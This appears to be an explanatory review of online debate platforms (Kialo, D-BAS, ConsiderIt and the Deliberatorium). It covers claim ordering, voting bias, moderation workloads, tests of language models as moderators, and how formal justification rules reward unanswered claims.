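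Thieyre and colleagues objected to the scoring rule because one unanswered con defeats a thesis no matter how many pros it has, and a single new claim can flip the verdict. They instead gave each claim a strength between 0 and 1, which its pros raise and its cons lower, and tested how soon a reader gets the right strengths for the thesis and the claims directly beneath it. The best of their seven reading orders went through the tree level by level, alternating between the strongest pros and the strongest cons. With that order, a reader had fairly accurate strengths for these claims after about a third of the debate. When they counted all claims equally, reading branch by branch did best, as it had for Young and colleagues. The best order therefore depends on whether the reader wants to form a view on the car ban or understand everything people said about it.

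They also found that, with one of their three ways of calculating strength, the error of the earliest-first order peaked when the reader had seen 11% to 12% of the debate. At that point, 62% of the claims added were pros, compared with 54% for the alternating order. They suspect this is because the person who starts a debate usually agrees with the thesis and writes the first claims. But both studies are simulations, and neither measured what real people concluded from reading part of a debate.

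### Good claims or well-placed ones

The votes used to sort claims may partly reflect where each claim stood on the page, not only how good it is. Breitner (2020), who had just enabled voting for a group debate on Kialo, told a mailing list for users of the Haskell programming language that the site orders claims by their votes when voting is switched on. A claim that gets a few good votes early moves up, where more people see it, while a better claim further down may get no votes.

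Kialo has partial remedies. In the classroom version, users can see each other's votes by default, but admins can hide them so that students don't vote "with the crowd", according to Kialo's *About Voting*. Young and colleagues report that people on the public site vote near the end of a discussion, without seeing earlier votes. This prevents copying and gives late claims a better chance, but it doesn't lead anyone to the fortieth item on a list. Guided Voting does, because it takes users through every claim they haven't voted on, according to Kialo. Someone might finish that in a debate of 68 claims, but is unlikely to in one of 1,250.

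Votes are also scarce. In the crawl by Thieyre and colleagues, half of all claims had no votes and three-quarters had at most one. A claim with a single vote of 4 gets a perfect score and ranks above a claim whose 30 votes average 3.5, so one person's vote can make a claim "most liked". The scarcity may also explain why sorting by likes gained so little over sorting by time, since the two orders are the same where nobody has voted.

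To separate the effect of an argument's merit on its likes from the effect of its position, researchers would have to show the same list to different voters in random orders. Young and colleagues had only finished debates. They suggest that likes go to better arguments, which is plausible, but their results can't show how many of those likes were due to a favorable position on the page.

### D-BAS: one exchange at a time

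Computer scientists at the University of Düsseldorf tried to avoid long lists of arguments with their Dialog-Based Argumentation System (D-BAS), which holds a conversation with each user, built from what earlier users wrote. A supporter of the car ban would choose that proposal and then select or write a reason, such as cleaner air. D-BAS would respond with one objection from another user, perhaps "Most of the pollution comes from heating".

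The user can then reject the objection, accept it and its conclusion, accept it but deny that it proves anything about the ban, accept it but say that a stronger argument supports the opposite conclusion, or move on. D-BAS uses that response to choose the next argument. It can also use any new reason the user gives in other people's conversations.

In *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve describe a field test in which students discussed how their department should cope with a doubling of student numbers. They say it lasted two weeks, though the discussion was open from 9 to 28 May 2017. It had 318 visitors, and the 47 who logged in were the only ones able to write anything. Participants added 255 statements, including 22 proposals. Most proposals attracted more than ten statements, and chains of argument averaged three or four steps. The researchers checked the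 responses by hand and found that every one made sense as a reply to the argument before it.

D-BAS users found and merged five duplicates, about 2% of the statements, and the researchers saw no others. That is encouraging, but D-BAS, like Kialo, also suggests similar statements as people type. Krauthoff and colleagues credit the result to the users' reviews rather than the dialogue.

The main drawback was that people lost track of where they were in the debate. In a follow-up survey, users liked the general idea but rated the conversation lower for clarity and predictability. This seems hard to avoid, because someone who sees one exchange at a time can't tell how much of the debate is left. The researchers planned to add a small map. They also had to split three contributions by hand because users had put several points in each.

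The test was a mild one for a system meant to handle large debates. The participants were computer science students, there was no comparison group, and 255 statements is only a little above Kialo's mean. The list problem also didn't disappear completely, since users still had to pick from a list of proposals, which had grown to 24 by the end. Once a user picks a proposal, the software decides which objection they see, and a poor choice could hide a good argument as effectively as placing it at the bottom of a long list.

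### ConsiderIt: a short list of one's own

ConsiderIt, from the University of Washington, keeps the pro–con list but has each user build a short personal one. The user sees four pros and four cons at a time. Clicking on a point copies it into the user's own list, and another point takes its place. Users can also write points of up to 140 characters, which then become available to others. They mark their overall position on a slider between support and opposition.

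The ranking that decides which points appear first addresses the problem with likes. It combines three scores with equal weight, a choice the designers call arbitrary. The first score is the share of viewers who picked the point. If 8 of 20 viewers picked one point and 100 of 400 picked another, they score 0.40 and 0.25, although the second point has far more picks. A new point starts with a perfect first score because its author is its only viewer and has already picked it. The second score rewards points that supporters and opponents pick at similar rates. The third counts picks, which gives older points back some of their advantage but stops a point with only three viewers from ranking too high.

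In *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues tested the ConsiderIt site on nine Washington State ballot measures before the November 2010 election. The site had 8,813 unique visitors, of whom 468 recorded a position on at least one measure. They wrote 344 points, an average of 38 per measure, with 113 on the busiest one. Each personal list had only about four points.

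Of the 678 lists that contained anything, 41% had at least one pro and one con. In some lists, a user with a clear stance had picked a point by another user with a clear stance, and about a third of these lists included a point from the opposing side. These figures look good for a heated election, but Kriplean and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim that the format caused them. The other 503 lists stayed empty, partly because some people never found out how to add points. Users also struggled to decide which factual claims to trust. The researchers had not yet measured how many points were repeats.

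Krauthoff and colleagues point to a more basic limitation: lists like these have no place for counter-arguments. ConsiderIt had a discussion forum where people could comment on a point, but it was separate from the lists. The reply "Most customers come on foot or by bus" would have to go into the pro column as a separate point, with nothing linking it to the worry about shops. A reader could copy the worry into a personal list and never see the reply, which Kialo would show directly beneath it.

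## Checking, moving and returning claims: the work of moderators

A point on ConsiderIt only has to go in the right one of two columns. In an argument tree it also has to sit under the right claim, and in a deliberation map it needs the right type as well, so there is more to check. Under MIT's instructions for the Collaboratorium, the first version of the Deliberatorium, moderators check new posts, move posts and whole threads that belong elsewhere, and delete clearly inappropriate ones.

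The time a check takes depends mostly on how much of the tree the moderator has to read.

| What the moderator checks | A post that fails | What the moderator has to read |
|---|---|---|
| It makes one point | "Shops would lose customers, and the police couldn't enforce a ban" | The post |
| It has the right type | "Most customers come on foot or by bus", entered as a pro under the worry about shops | The post and the claim above it |
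| It is in the right place | "The buses are already full", entered under the claim about clean air | The post and every branch where it might belong |
| It is new | "Retailers would suffer" | Possibly the whole tree |

A moderator can change a pro to a con in seconds, but splitting a post in two means deciding what its author meant, so the moderator returns it with a comment and checks it again after the author has revised it. One badly formed post can easily need two or three checks.

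Moving a claim also moves everything beneath it, so the moderator has to check that the replies still fit. Editing a claim can also leave it with replies that no longer fit. Suppose a moderator narrows "Shops would lose customers" to "Furniture shops would lose customers", because the author was thinking of people who need a car to take a table home. The reply "Most customers come on foot or by bus" may still be true of the centre as a whole, but it no longer answers the claim above it. According to *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models*, ADBL2, which estimates whether one claim supports or attacks another, lets users recheck existing links after an edit like this.

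### Two moderators for 220 students

The Deliberatorium's first large evaluation, at the University of Naples, gives the best idea of how many posts fail these checks. It was probably the field test that MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* dates to December 2007. In Klein's account on the Management Innovation eXchange, 220 information engineering students, supported by two part-time moderators, discussed what use Italy should make of biofuels. In three weeks they built a map from nearly 2,000 posts, and experts on the subject judged it remarkably comprehensive and well organised.

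The students structured about two-thirds of their posts correctly at first and about 85% by the end. Nearly all the other posts needed only a simple fix, such as changing an "idea" to a "pro". If the improvement was steady, about 480 of the 2,000 posts needed some repair.

The error rate fell by more than half in three weeks. The moderators' comments probably taught students the format, but practice would also have helped, and the students who found it hardest may have stopped posting.

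Nearly 2,000 posts in 21 days is about 95 a day. Klein doesn't give the moderators' hours, but at an assumed five minutes a post, the two moderators would each have needed about four hours a day, weekends included. At two minutes a post, they would each have needed just over an hour and a half. Neither estimate includes time to recheck resubmitted posts. Five minutes is also far too short to search thoroughly for duplicates, since reading a map of that size takes almost three hours.

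Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as contributors improve. A moderator who spends five minutes on each post finds a faulty one every 15 minutes when a third are faulty, and every 33 minutes when 15% are. Kialo avoids much of this work by letting accepted writers post directly. If Naples had done the same, the students would have added about 14 malformed posts a day to the map at their final error rate, and those posts would have stayed there until somebody noticed them.

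### Light work or substantial work?

Klein was encouraged that two part-time moderators were enough for what he described as, in effect, a substantial book by more than 200 authors. Iandoli and Zollo (2010), in *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation*, seem to disagree, concluding that the map needed "substantial" moderation to keep it well organised and to make users confident with the format. Klein was also an author of that paper, so the difference is unlikely to be a dispute between rival teams.

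The accounts differ even on the size of the trial. Iandoli and Zollo describe a community of 160 people who produced around 5,000 posts in three weeks, to their knowledge the largest online argument map ever built. Gürkan and Iandoli (2014), in *Argument Mapping and Content Fusion to Support the Analysis and Synthesis*, analysed more than 3,000 posts by about 160 participants. These could be different trials, but it would be odd for researchers from the same group to run two three-week debates of record size and mention only one at a time.

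The numbers would fit a single trial in which 220 students enrolled and 160 were active. Those 160 might have submitted about 3,000 entries for the map, of which the moderators eventually released nearly 2,000, and written another 2,000 comments alongside it. This is a guess, but it fits Iandoli and Zollo's finding that considerable communication took place outside the map, possibly because the format did not allow ordinary conversation.

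The count matters a good deal for the workload. If two moderators shared the work for three weeks and spent five minutes on each post, their days would have looked like this:

| Posts to check | Posts a day | Hours a day for each moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 143 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 238 | 10 |

Ten hours a day is more than part-time work, so the moderators either didn't check the comments or spent much less than five minutes on each. Six hours a day is possible but still a substantial workload.

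The two descriptions are compatible, because even the lowest count, four hours a day, is both a part-time job and a substantial amount of moderation. Klein was comparing the effort with the size of the result, while Iandoli and Zollo were describing what the map needed to be usable. Iandoli and Zollo's description matters more for anyone planning a similar project, since without moderators a third of the early posts would have gone into the map with the wrong structure, and later posts would have been attached to them.

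Klein reports an even lighter load at Intel, where 73 volunteers, many from outside the company, discussed "open computing", the idea of giving users greater access to computing tools and data. One moderator supported them "with very little effort", and Klein puts the cost to Intel at close to zero. By contrast, a team had spent 160 hours summarising Intel's earlier forum on organisational health. But Klein doesn't report how many posts the volunteers wrote or how many hours the moderator worked, so the format may have saved labour, or there may have been less to moderate.

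### The Italian Democratic Party: 42 hours against three

The Italian Democratic Party's trial is more informative because it had a comparison group and a record of the hours. In 2012 the researchers invited party supporters to discuss electoral reform, mostly through the online community Insieme per il PD ("Together for the Democratic Party"). According to Participedia, 640 people enrolled, with an average age of 48. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 160, balanced by characteristics such as age and education. Two groups used a forum and two used the Deliberatorium, with similar interfaces so that the main difference would be the structure of the discussion. Participants had three weeks to discuss and a fourth to vote.

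As usual online, far fewer people took part than signed up. Of the 640 who enrolled, 373 logged on at least once and 194 wrote something (30% of those enrolled and 52% of those who logged on). The preliminary report, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Klein, Spada and Calabretta, 2012), gives the number involved as over 400, which matches neither the number who logged on nor the number who wrote.

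The team had ten moderators, all graduate students who already knew argument mapping. They checked the forum only for spam and abuse, but had to approve every post on the map before others could see it. They corrected simple mistakes, such as a misplaced post or a pro labelled as a con, and wrote to the author about anything less straightforward.

Moderating the map took 42 hours, compared with three for the forum. Shared among ten people over three weeks, 42 hours is only about 12 minutes a day each, and most of the work came in the first week. As in Naples, contributors seem to have learned the format fairly quickly. On a site with a steady stream of newcomers, the workload would fall less because some users would always be learning the format.

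After the debate, the researchers spent another 160 hours turning the forum posts into a map so that they could compare the two. Participedia therefore counts 163 hours of staff time for the forum and 42 for the map. But an organiser would need those 160 hours only if the goal was a map. The forum also produced more ideas, 290 against 78, so even with the 160 hours included, each idea took about 34 minutes of staff time on the forum and 32 on the map.

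The map had more than twice as many arguments per idea as the forum, so each argument took less than half as much staff time. The map reduces the organisers' work partly by having contributors split and place their own points, and none of these totals includes the time contributors spent doing so.

Two analyses disagree about how the map affected activity. Spada, Klein, Calabretta and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms*, concluded that it did not significantly affect how active people were or how many stayed. Calabretta (2018) later found, in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate*, that the forum had more activity overall but that people viewed and rated others' posts more on the map. The difference may depend on what counts as activity. People can write on a forum without first finding the right branch, but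 the single-point posts on a map are easier to rate.

Each format had some advantages in quality. Besides the extra arguments per idea, Calabretta found fewer self-referential arguments on the map, presumably ones in which people built on their own posts instead of answering others. Forum users, however, thought their collaboration had gone better. Participedia describes the Deliberatorium's interface as bulky and hard to navigate, so it is encouraging that people kept using it, though they knew they were taking part in research, which may have made them more patient.

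Participedia reports the researchers' view that maps suit debates with hundreds of people, where ideas are plentiful and arguments are scarce, while small groups that want to brainstorm may do better without one. That seems reasonable for a single trial in which everybody supported the same party. The case for 42 hours of moderation therefore depends on wanting the arguments, since the forum produced more ideas with three hours.

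### A map that nobody moderated

Klein's randomised comparison of rudeness on the Deliberatorium and a forum could also have shown what happens to a map without moderators, because nobody checked what either group wrote. The map had 812 posts with a mean toxicity of 0.14, and the forum had 915 with a mean of 0.19.

The trial measured only toxicity, not how many posts were in the wrong place, had the wrong type or repeated another post. If its participants made mistakes as often as the Naples students did at the start, about 270 of the 812 posts would have had the wrong structure. The true number could well be higher, because people who arrive through a social media advertisement have less reason to learn a format than students do. Anyone with access to the posts could still count the errors, which would be an easy way to find out how much moderators contribute.

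Even the toxicity result needs some care, because the scoring software gave a sarcastic remark about a "quote unquote expert" only 4 out of 100 but gave 76 to a sympathetic sentence that repeated somebody else's insult. People usually address each other in forum posts, while a map entry is a statement about the subject. Some of the difference in scores may come from this difference in form, and people may have been just as annoyed with each other. A less insulting page is still an improvement, but it could contain many misplaced claims.

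### Moderators who take sides

Under the Deliberatorium's rules, moderators check form and leave the content to others. On Kialo, the people who accept and move claims are often debating the subject themselves. For *Managing conflict in online debate communities*, Beck, Neupane and Carroll (2019) took part in the site for ten months and observed how its moderators worked. They found that conflict between moderators was typical and often came from their opposing beliefs and values. Some disagreement is natural on a debating site, but Beck and colleagues warn that it can distract moderators from looking after the debate and drive people off the site.

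A moderator can favour one side without rewording any claim. For example, "The buses are already full" could reasonably go in two places in the car-ban tree: as a direct objection to the ban, or as a reply to "Drivers would take the bus instead", which answers the worry about shops. Suppose nobody has replied to the claim about full buses, and the tree also contains the unanswered claim "Most customers come on foot or by bus".

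Under the formal rule, a claim is justified if everything that attacks it is unjustified. As a direct objection, the point about full buses is an unanswered attack on the thesis, so the thesis is not justified. If a moderator moves the point two levels down, it defeats only the claim that drivers would take the bus. The worry about shops is then the only attack on the thesis, and the point about customers on foot still defeats it, so the thesis becomes justified. A supporter and an opponent of the ban could each sincerely defend the place that happens to help their side.

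Moderators can also influence a discussion by returning claims. An admin who dislikes a suggestion can ask for clearer wording, then a source, then a narrower claim. Each request may be fair, but a newcomer may give up after the second. On Kialo, the suggestion stays hidden until its author responds, and any replies the author has suggested beneath it have to wait too.

In his 2007 design paper, Klein warned that editors might be biased or incompetent, or might miss problems because the map was so large. According to Participedia, moderators' personal views could also lead them to put posts where their authors didn't intend. The moderators in the Democratic Party trial were a professor's graduate students, there to run an experiment. On a public site, the people most willing to moderate a debate about a car ban are probably those who care most about the issue.

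Beck and colleagues propose that the interface should show each moderator's position on the issue. An author whose claim has moved could then see that an opponent of the ban moved it, and a debate's owner could see that all five admins were on the same side. This would take almost no effort and wouldn't require anyone to be neutral, but people might start to dismiss sound decisions because of who made them. The proposal is based on participant observation, which can identify a source of conflict, but it would take a trial to find out whether the labels reduce it.

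In 2007, Klein suggested borrowing meta-moderation from Slashdot, where users review moderators' decisions. This would catch a moderator who repeatedly moved one side's claims out of sight, but it would also add work for volunteers. So would requiring a supporter and an opponent to agree on each disputed move. Applying the extra check only to moves near the top of the tree, which are the most likely to affect the thesis, would limit this work.

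### Language models as moderators: a weak early result

A program could check posts at any hour without tiring. An early test, in *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024), used discussions from Polis, a site where people submit short comments about a topic and vote on each other's. Polis has no tree, so comments can't be in the wrong branch, but its moderators do some of the same work. Under its guidelines, they should remove comments that are irrelevant, repeat an earlier point or contain several ideas.

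Human moderators rejected 289 of 896 comments (32%) in a discussion about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and 294 of 752 (39%) across four discussions in New Zealand on biodiversity, fresh water, taxes and housing. These shares are close to the third of posts that the Naples students got wrong at first, but the Deliberatorium returned faulty posts for repair instead of rejecting them.

Bhatia and Sukthankar gave the comments to Mixtral, a language model with freely downloadable weights, and compared its decisions with the human ones. They tried eight set-ups. In the simplest, the model had to accept a comment, reject it or output "unsure". Others offered more detailed reasons for rejection, had the model write out its reasoning first, or had it identify the problem and the solution in each comment.

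They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the model's rejections that were right with the share of bad comments it caught:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of comments that both the model and the humans rejected, FP the number that only the model rejected, and FN the number that only the humans rejected. A perfect score is 1. The simplest set-up did best, with an average of 0.24, and the others scored between 0.08 and 0.20. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable comments that the model rejected, averaged between 2% and 8%.

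On the Bowling Green comments, the simplest set-up had an F1 of 0.26 and a false positive rate of 6%. These figures imply that the model caught about 50 of the 289 comments that humans rejected (roughly one in six) and wrongly rejected about 36 of the 607 that they accepted. A program that rejected every comment would have had a higher F1, 0.49, so F1 alone is a poor guide to whether a moderator is useful.

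Part of the failure came from the design of the test. The model processed each comment separately, so it couldn't detect repeated points, but the human decisions it had to match included removing repeats. Bhatia and Sukthankar explain that all the comments together often exceeded the model's memory. Current models can handle a discussion of that size. The human decisions are also an imperfect standard, because each organiser sets its own policy and moderators decide quickly.

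Bhatia and Sukthankar concluded that the model could not replace human moderators, but that its low false positive rate made it suitable for helping them. The second conclusion is doubtful at these error rates because the model would save moderators hardly any work. If it misses five bad comments out of six, a human still has to read everything it accepts, and more than 40% of its rejections in Bowling Green were wrong.

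They also preferred a lenient model, because other users will still vote on a comment it wrongly accepts, whereas hardly anyone will see one it wrongly rejects. That argument is good for Polis but weaker for a tree, where a misplaced claim that gets through can collect a dozen replies before anybody notices, and the moderator then has to find a new place for all of them.

### Splitting and sorting with a newer model

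Babatunde, Nnanna and Klein (2025), in *Moderating Large Scale Online Deliberative Processes with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave ChatGPT-4o tasks closer to the Deliberatorium's. The model had to split posts that contained several ideas, sort the ideas into solutions, metrics (ways to judge a solution) and barriers, and extract the arguments and label them as pros or cons. In the traffic debate, "Charge drivers to enter" would be a solution, the number of people who can reach the centre a metric, and a lack of space on buses a barrier.

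Babatunde and colleagues found that the model split and sorted posts well when the prompt included a few worked examples. It was weakest at deciding whether an argument was a pro or a con. This is roughly what one would expect from the list of checks, since a moderator can split a post without reading anything else but needs the claim above it to choose the label. The model also did not have to find the right branch in a map of 2,000 entries, which is the slowest part of the job for a human.

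The results are better than those on Polis, but the tasks differed, so the comparison can't show how much the models improved between the two tests. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. A useful new test would run a current model on a finished map in which some claims had been deliberately moved, mislabelled or copied, and count how many of these errors it fixes and how many other claims it wrongly changes.

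The Naples figures give a rough idea of how accurate such a model would have to be. Of 2,000 posts, about 480 needed repair. Suppose a model catches 90% of the faulty posts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would pass about 590 posts to the moderators, who could check them in 49 hours at five minutes each, compared with 167 hours for all 2,000. About 50 faulty posts would get through. With Mixtral's error rates from Bowling Green, the moderators would check only about 170 posts, but around 400 faulty ones would get through.

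ADBL2 gives a probability for "support" and "attack" instead of a bare label, which could help moderators choose which posts to review. A moderator could let the program handle a reply scored as 98% likely to be an attack and personally check one scored at 55%. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 98 in 100 replies scored at 98% are attacks. Organisers would have to test that on their own debates.

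If a model can split posts well, contributors may also no longer need to sort their own. Klein asked them to do so in 2007 because moderators could not sort everything for a large crowd. Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on the Brazilian House of Representatives' online discussions, told him that some people only want to give a testimony, and suggested letting everyone write as they like while the moderators organise the result. That would have given human moderators even more work than the Deliberatorium did. But the shopkeeper who wanted to charge drivers instead of banning cars could now post the whole message and let a model propose three entries.

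The shopkeeper should still have the final say. A program might change "A ban would ruin my trade" to "Shops would lose customers", which is tidier but turns one person's fear about one shop into a claim about every shop in the centre. It might also put the entry about buses under the ban instead of the charge. The shopkeeper can spot either mistake in a few seconds, while a moderator who sees only the finished entries has no reason to suspect one.

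Replacing human moderators with a model would probably end the personal quarrels that Beck and colleagues saw on Kialo, but would not guarantee neutral decisions. Bhatia and Sukthankar warn that models can inherit biases from their training data. Beck and colleagues' remedy of showing a moderator's declared position in the interface would be hard to apply, because a model has none. Organisers could instead test the model with two mirrored debates, one about banning cars and one about keeping them, using the same claims but swapping the pro and con labels at the top level. If the model returned more of the drivers' claims than the cyclists' in both debates, they would have good reason to suspect bias.

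## Deep branches: few replies and an unearned last word

Moderators can put a claim in the right place, but they can't make anyone answer it. In the car-ban tree, "Most customers come on foot or by bus" is the last claim in its branch. It may be unanswered because it is correct, or because nobody has opened that branch since the cyclist posted it.

### Views, votes and replies

If 200 people read the cyclist's claim and none replied, that is some evidence that the claim holds up, since a few of those readers probably wanted to refute it. If nobody read it, the lack of replies is no evidence, but the tree looks the same in both cases.

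Someone who votes on a claim has presumably read it, but voting takes a second, while writing a good rebuttal might mean finding out how people travel to the shops. A claim can therefore easily have many votes and no replies, and such a claim is very different from one nobody has seen.

Views are the hardest of these for outsiders to study. Kialo could count how often people open claims at each level, but it doesn't seem to have published the figures. Boschi and colleagues collected the votes on every claim in their crawl of Kialo, but they break down only replies by level, not votes. Votes are scarce throughout Kialo, so a deep claim without any is not unusual.

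Published collections of Kialo's impact votes, such as the one behind *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification*, are a poor guide to how voting changes with depth because they leave out neglected claims. Researchers use them to train programs that predict how persuasive a claim is, so they keep only claims with several votes and reasonable agreement among the voters. If 40 of 100 claims at level 1 passed this filter but only three of 100 at level 6, the remaining claims could still have the same average number of votes at both levels, which would make depth look irrelevant. The share of claims that pass at each level would be much more informative than the votes on those that do.

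### Where the replies are

In most Kialo debates, 40% to 60% of replies are pros. Boschi and colleagues found that in these debates, claims at the middle levels received the most replies on average, and deeper claims received fewer.

The average number of replies per claim at a level is the number of claims one level further down divided by the number at this level. If a tree has 40 claims at level 3 and 30 at level 4, the claims at level 3 have 0.75 replies each on average. The average is always zero at the deepest level, so part of the decline follows from how the average is calculated.

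Boschi and colleagues also had to combine trees of very different depths. They lined the trees up by their deepest levels and counted upward from there. They expected claims at the same distance from the bottom to get similar numbers of replies.

But this groups the thesis of a tree with a depth of two with the level-8 claims of a tree with a depth of ten. Theses get far more replies than ordinary claims, so the theses of short trees may account for part of the peak in the middle.

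Counting levels down from the thesis instead would show whether a claim at level 6 gets fewer replies than one at level 2. Boschi and colleagues offer their data on request, so this would be fairly easy to check. Until somebody checks, the safest conclusion is that replies become scarce towards the end of a branch, not at any particular level.

### Why people stop replying

Boschi and colleagues suggest that readers may tire as they read deeper into a tree, and leave it to future work to separate fatigue from other causes. The idea is plausible, but the pattern of replies is weak evidence for it. Their artificial trees, which grew by preferential attachment, also had the most replies in the middle, even though the simulation did not include fatigue.

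Deep claims have also had less time to attract replies. A reply always comes after the claim it answers, so a claim at level 6 is newer than the five above it. Waiting for an admin's approval can leave it even less time. The crawl was a snapshot, so some claims it recorded as unanswered may have received replies later.

Deep claims tend to be narrower, too. Almost anyone in the city can say something about a car ban, but few know how Saturday shoppers travel. And some branches end because somebody has settled the matter, for example by posting a bus company passenger count that answers the question and needs no further reply.

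Newness seems certain to play some part because it follows from how trees grow, and narrowness very probably does too. Fatigue is harder to establish. One could test for it by using the posting times in the crawl to compare claims of the same age at different levels. If the deeper ones still got fewer replies, view counts would show whether people had failed to reach them or had read them and had nothing to add. The remedy depends on the answer, since a new claim only needs time, a narrow one needs an expert, and a settled one is best left alone.

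### A verdict that depends on where people stopped

Under the formal rule that Boschi and colleagues use, a claim without replies is justified by default. Whoever writes last in a branch can therefore decide the status of everything above it. Suppose people add to the branch about shops one con at a time, and nobody challenges the claim about clean air:

| Latest claim in the branch | Is the thesis justified? |
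|---|---|
| None yet | Yes |
| "Shops would lose customers" | No |
| "Most customers come on foot or by bus" | Yes |
| "On Saturdays most of them drive" | No |
| "That figure comes from a single car park" | Yes |

With a single chain of cons like this one, the thesis is justified whenever the number of cons is even, however good or bad the claims are. The ban loses if the council closes the debate after the claim about Saturdays, but wins if the council waits another day.

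Pros don't protect a claim either, because under this rule a claim falls if somebody defeats any of its pros. If a resident answers "The air would be cleaner" with "Most of the pollution comes from heating", and nobody replies, the thesis is no longer justified, even if everyone agrees that the shops would be fine. Adding the pro about air therefore hurt the case for the ban.

Boschi and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this rule treats support almost as logical necessity. They keep it because they want to be sceptical in online debates, where trust is low and misinformation is common. Their motive is reasonable, but people usually offer pros as independent reasons, and losing one of five rarely makes a proposal indefensible.

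### The chance that a claim is justified

The same rule leads to an equation for how likely a claim at each level is to be justified:

p(h) = Σ over k of [q × p(h+1) + (1 − q) × (1 − p(h+1))]^k × p(k|h)

Here h is the level and p(h) is the probability that a claim at that level is justified. q is the share of replies that are pros, and p(k|h) is the probability that a claim at level h has exactly k replies. The sum runs over all values of k from zero. The calculation starts at the deepest level, where p(h) is 1 because no claim has a reply, and works upwards.

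The expression in square brackets is the probability that one reply is harmless, meaning that it is either a justified pro, with probability q × p(h+1), or an unjustified con, with probability (1 − q) × (1 − p(h+1)). A claim with k replies is justified only if all of them are harmless, so the expression is raised to the power k. For a claim with no replies, k is zero and the result is 1, which matches the default rule.

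Suppose pros and cons are equally common, so that q = 0.5. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 whatever the value of p(h+1), because half of p(h+1) and half of 1 − p(h+1) always add up to a half. Suppose also that the number of replies follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, which gives 13.5% of claims no replies, 27.1% one, 27.1% two, 18.0% three, and so on. The sum is then

0.135 + 0.271 × 0.5 + 0.271 × 0.25 + 0.180 × 0.125 + … = e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

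About 37% of claims at every level above the deepest are therefore justified. The first term, 0.135, comes from claims that nobody answered. These make up more than a third of the justified claims but less than a seventh of all claims at these levels.

With other shares of pros, the result depends on the distance from the bottom. These are the values from the equation with the same mean of two replies:

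| Steps above the deepest level | 10% pros | 50% pros | 90% pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

If most replies are cons, the probability goes up and down from one level to the next. The unanswered claims at the bottom defeat many of the claims above them, so fewer of those can defeat claims one level higher. If most replies are pros, the probability falls steadily towards the thesis, because one successful con near the bottom can defeat a whole chain of supporting claims. Boschi and colleagues proved that the first pattern holds for any share of pros below one half and the second for any share above it, as long as the distribution of replies is the same at every level except the deepest. They also simulated 500 trees of depth eight for each of the three shares in the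 table, and the results agreed well with the equation.

### Kialo's justified claims are mostly its unanswered ones

Boschi and colleagues found that the share of justified claims at each level of a Kialo debate closely followed the share of leaves at that level, in hostile debates as well as balanced ones. Since most Kialo debates have roughly as many pros as cons, the equation would instead predict the same share of justified claims at every level above the deepest. In debates with more than 80% pros, claims were also more likely to be justified the further they were from the thesis.

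Claims on Kialo are not equally likely to get replies at every level. Suppose half the claims at one level are leaves, and pros and cons are equally common. All the leaves are justified. Each answered claim has at least one reply, and each reply has an even chance of being harmless, so at most half of the answered claims are justified. Between 50% and 75% of the claims at that level are therefore justified, and at least two-thirds of those have no replies.

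Boschi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without counting leaves. If p(0|h) is the share of claims at a level that have no replies, the share of the answered claims that are justified is

(p(h) − p(0|h)) / (1 − p(0|h))

In the Poisson example this gives (0.368 − 0.135) / (1 − 0.135), or about 27% instead of 37%.

On Kialo, the effect of the change depended on the debate's share of pros. In hostile debates, with fewer than 30% pros, it revealed the up-and-down pattern that the large number of leaves had hidden. In debates with more than 80% pros, answered claims further from the thesis were still more likely to be justified. In balanced debates, whether a claim was justified depended mainly on how many replies it had. With equal numbers of pros and cons, a claim has a 50% chance of being justified if it has one reply, 25% if it has two and 12.5% if it has three. Claims deep in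 a branch were still often justified because few people had replied to them.

Excluding leaves from the count also doesn't remove their influence. In the small tree about the car ban, "Most customers come on foot or by bus" would no longer be counted among the justified claims, but it would still defeat the objection about shops and so restore the thesis.

### Silence is not assent

The default rule comes from formal argumentation theory. Boschi and colleagues explain that it assumes the tree already contains everything relevant and that a claim is acceptable until somebody shows otherwise. The rule is sensible for a finished debate among people who have read it all, but few people read all of a large public tree, and people are still adding to it.

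Boschi and colleagues discuss the objection at some length, pointing out that an unanswered claim is justified only until somebody rebuts it. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it fits poorly with their advice that readers look at the levels where justified claims are most common. In debates with mostly pros, they suggest starting at the deepest level and working up. A reader with little time would then spend it on claims that few people have tested.

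They also mention the argument that false claims rarely go unchallenged in a vigorous debate. This may be true near the thesis, but a debate can be vigorous at level 1 and have few or no replies at level 7. Their other defence is that Kialo's moderators keep out trolling and insults, but it isn't the moderators' job to check whether a polite, well-placed claim is true. By contrast, in AI debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the judge can at least rule on the last claim in a branch.

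Boschi and colleagues propose that future work count a claim as justified when most of its replies favour it, so that a single late con can't defeat it. Another remedy is to give more weight to replies that have themselves attracted votes or replies. Either would make the verdict less fragile, but votes are too scarce on Kialo to separate most claims, and popular claims near the top would gain the most.

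Their suggestion to highlight claims that could easily lose their justified status seems more useful. A platform could work out the verdict on the thesis twice, once with a leaf accepted and once with it rejected. In the small tree, rejecting the claim about customers on foot would reverse the verdict, so someone should check that claim. If "The buses are already full" also stood unanswered directly under the thesis, the verdict would go against the ban either way, and the check would be less urgent. The test would show which unanswered claims the verdict depends on, though not whether they are true.

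### How a branch loses its subject

Replies far down a branch can also have little to do with the thesis, even if every one of them is a good reply to the claim above. Suppose somebody supports "Shops would lose customers" like this:

- Thesis: The city should ban private cars from its centre.
  - Con: Shops would lose customers.
    - Pro: Shops lose customers to online retailers every year.
      - Con: Online sales fell last year.

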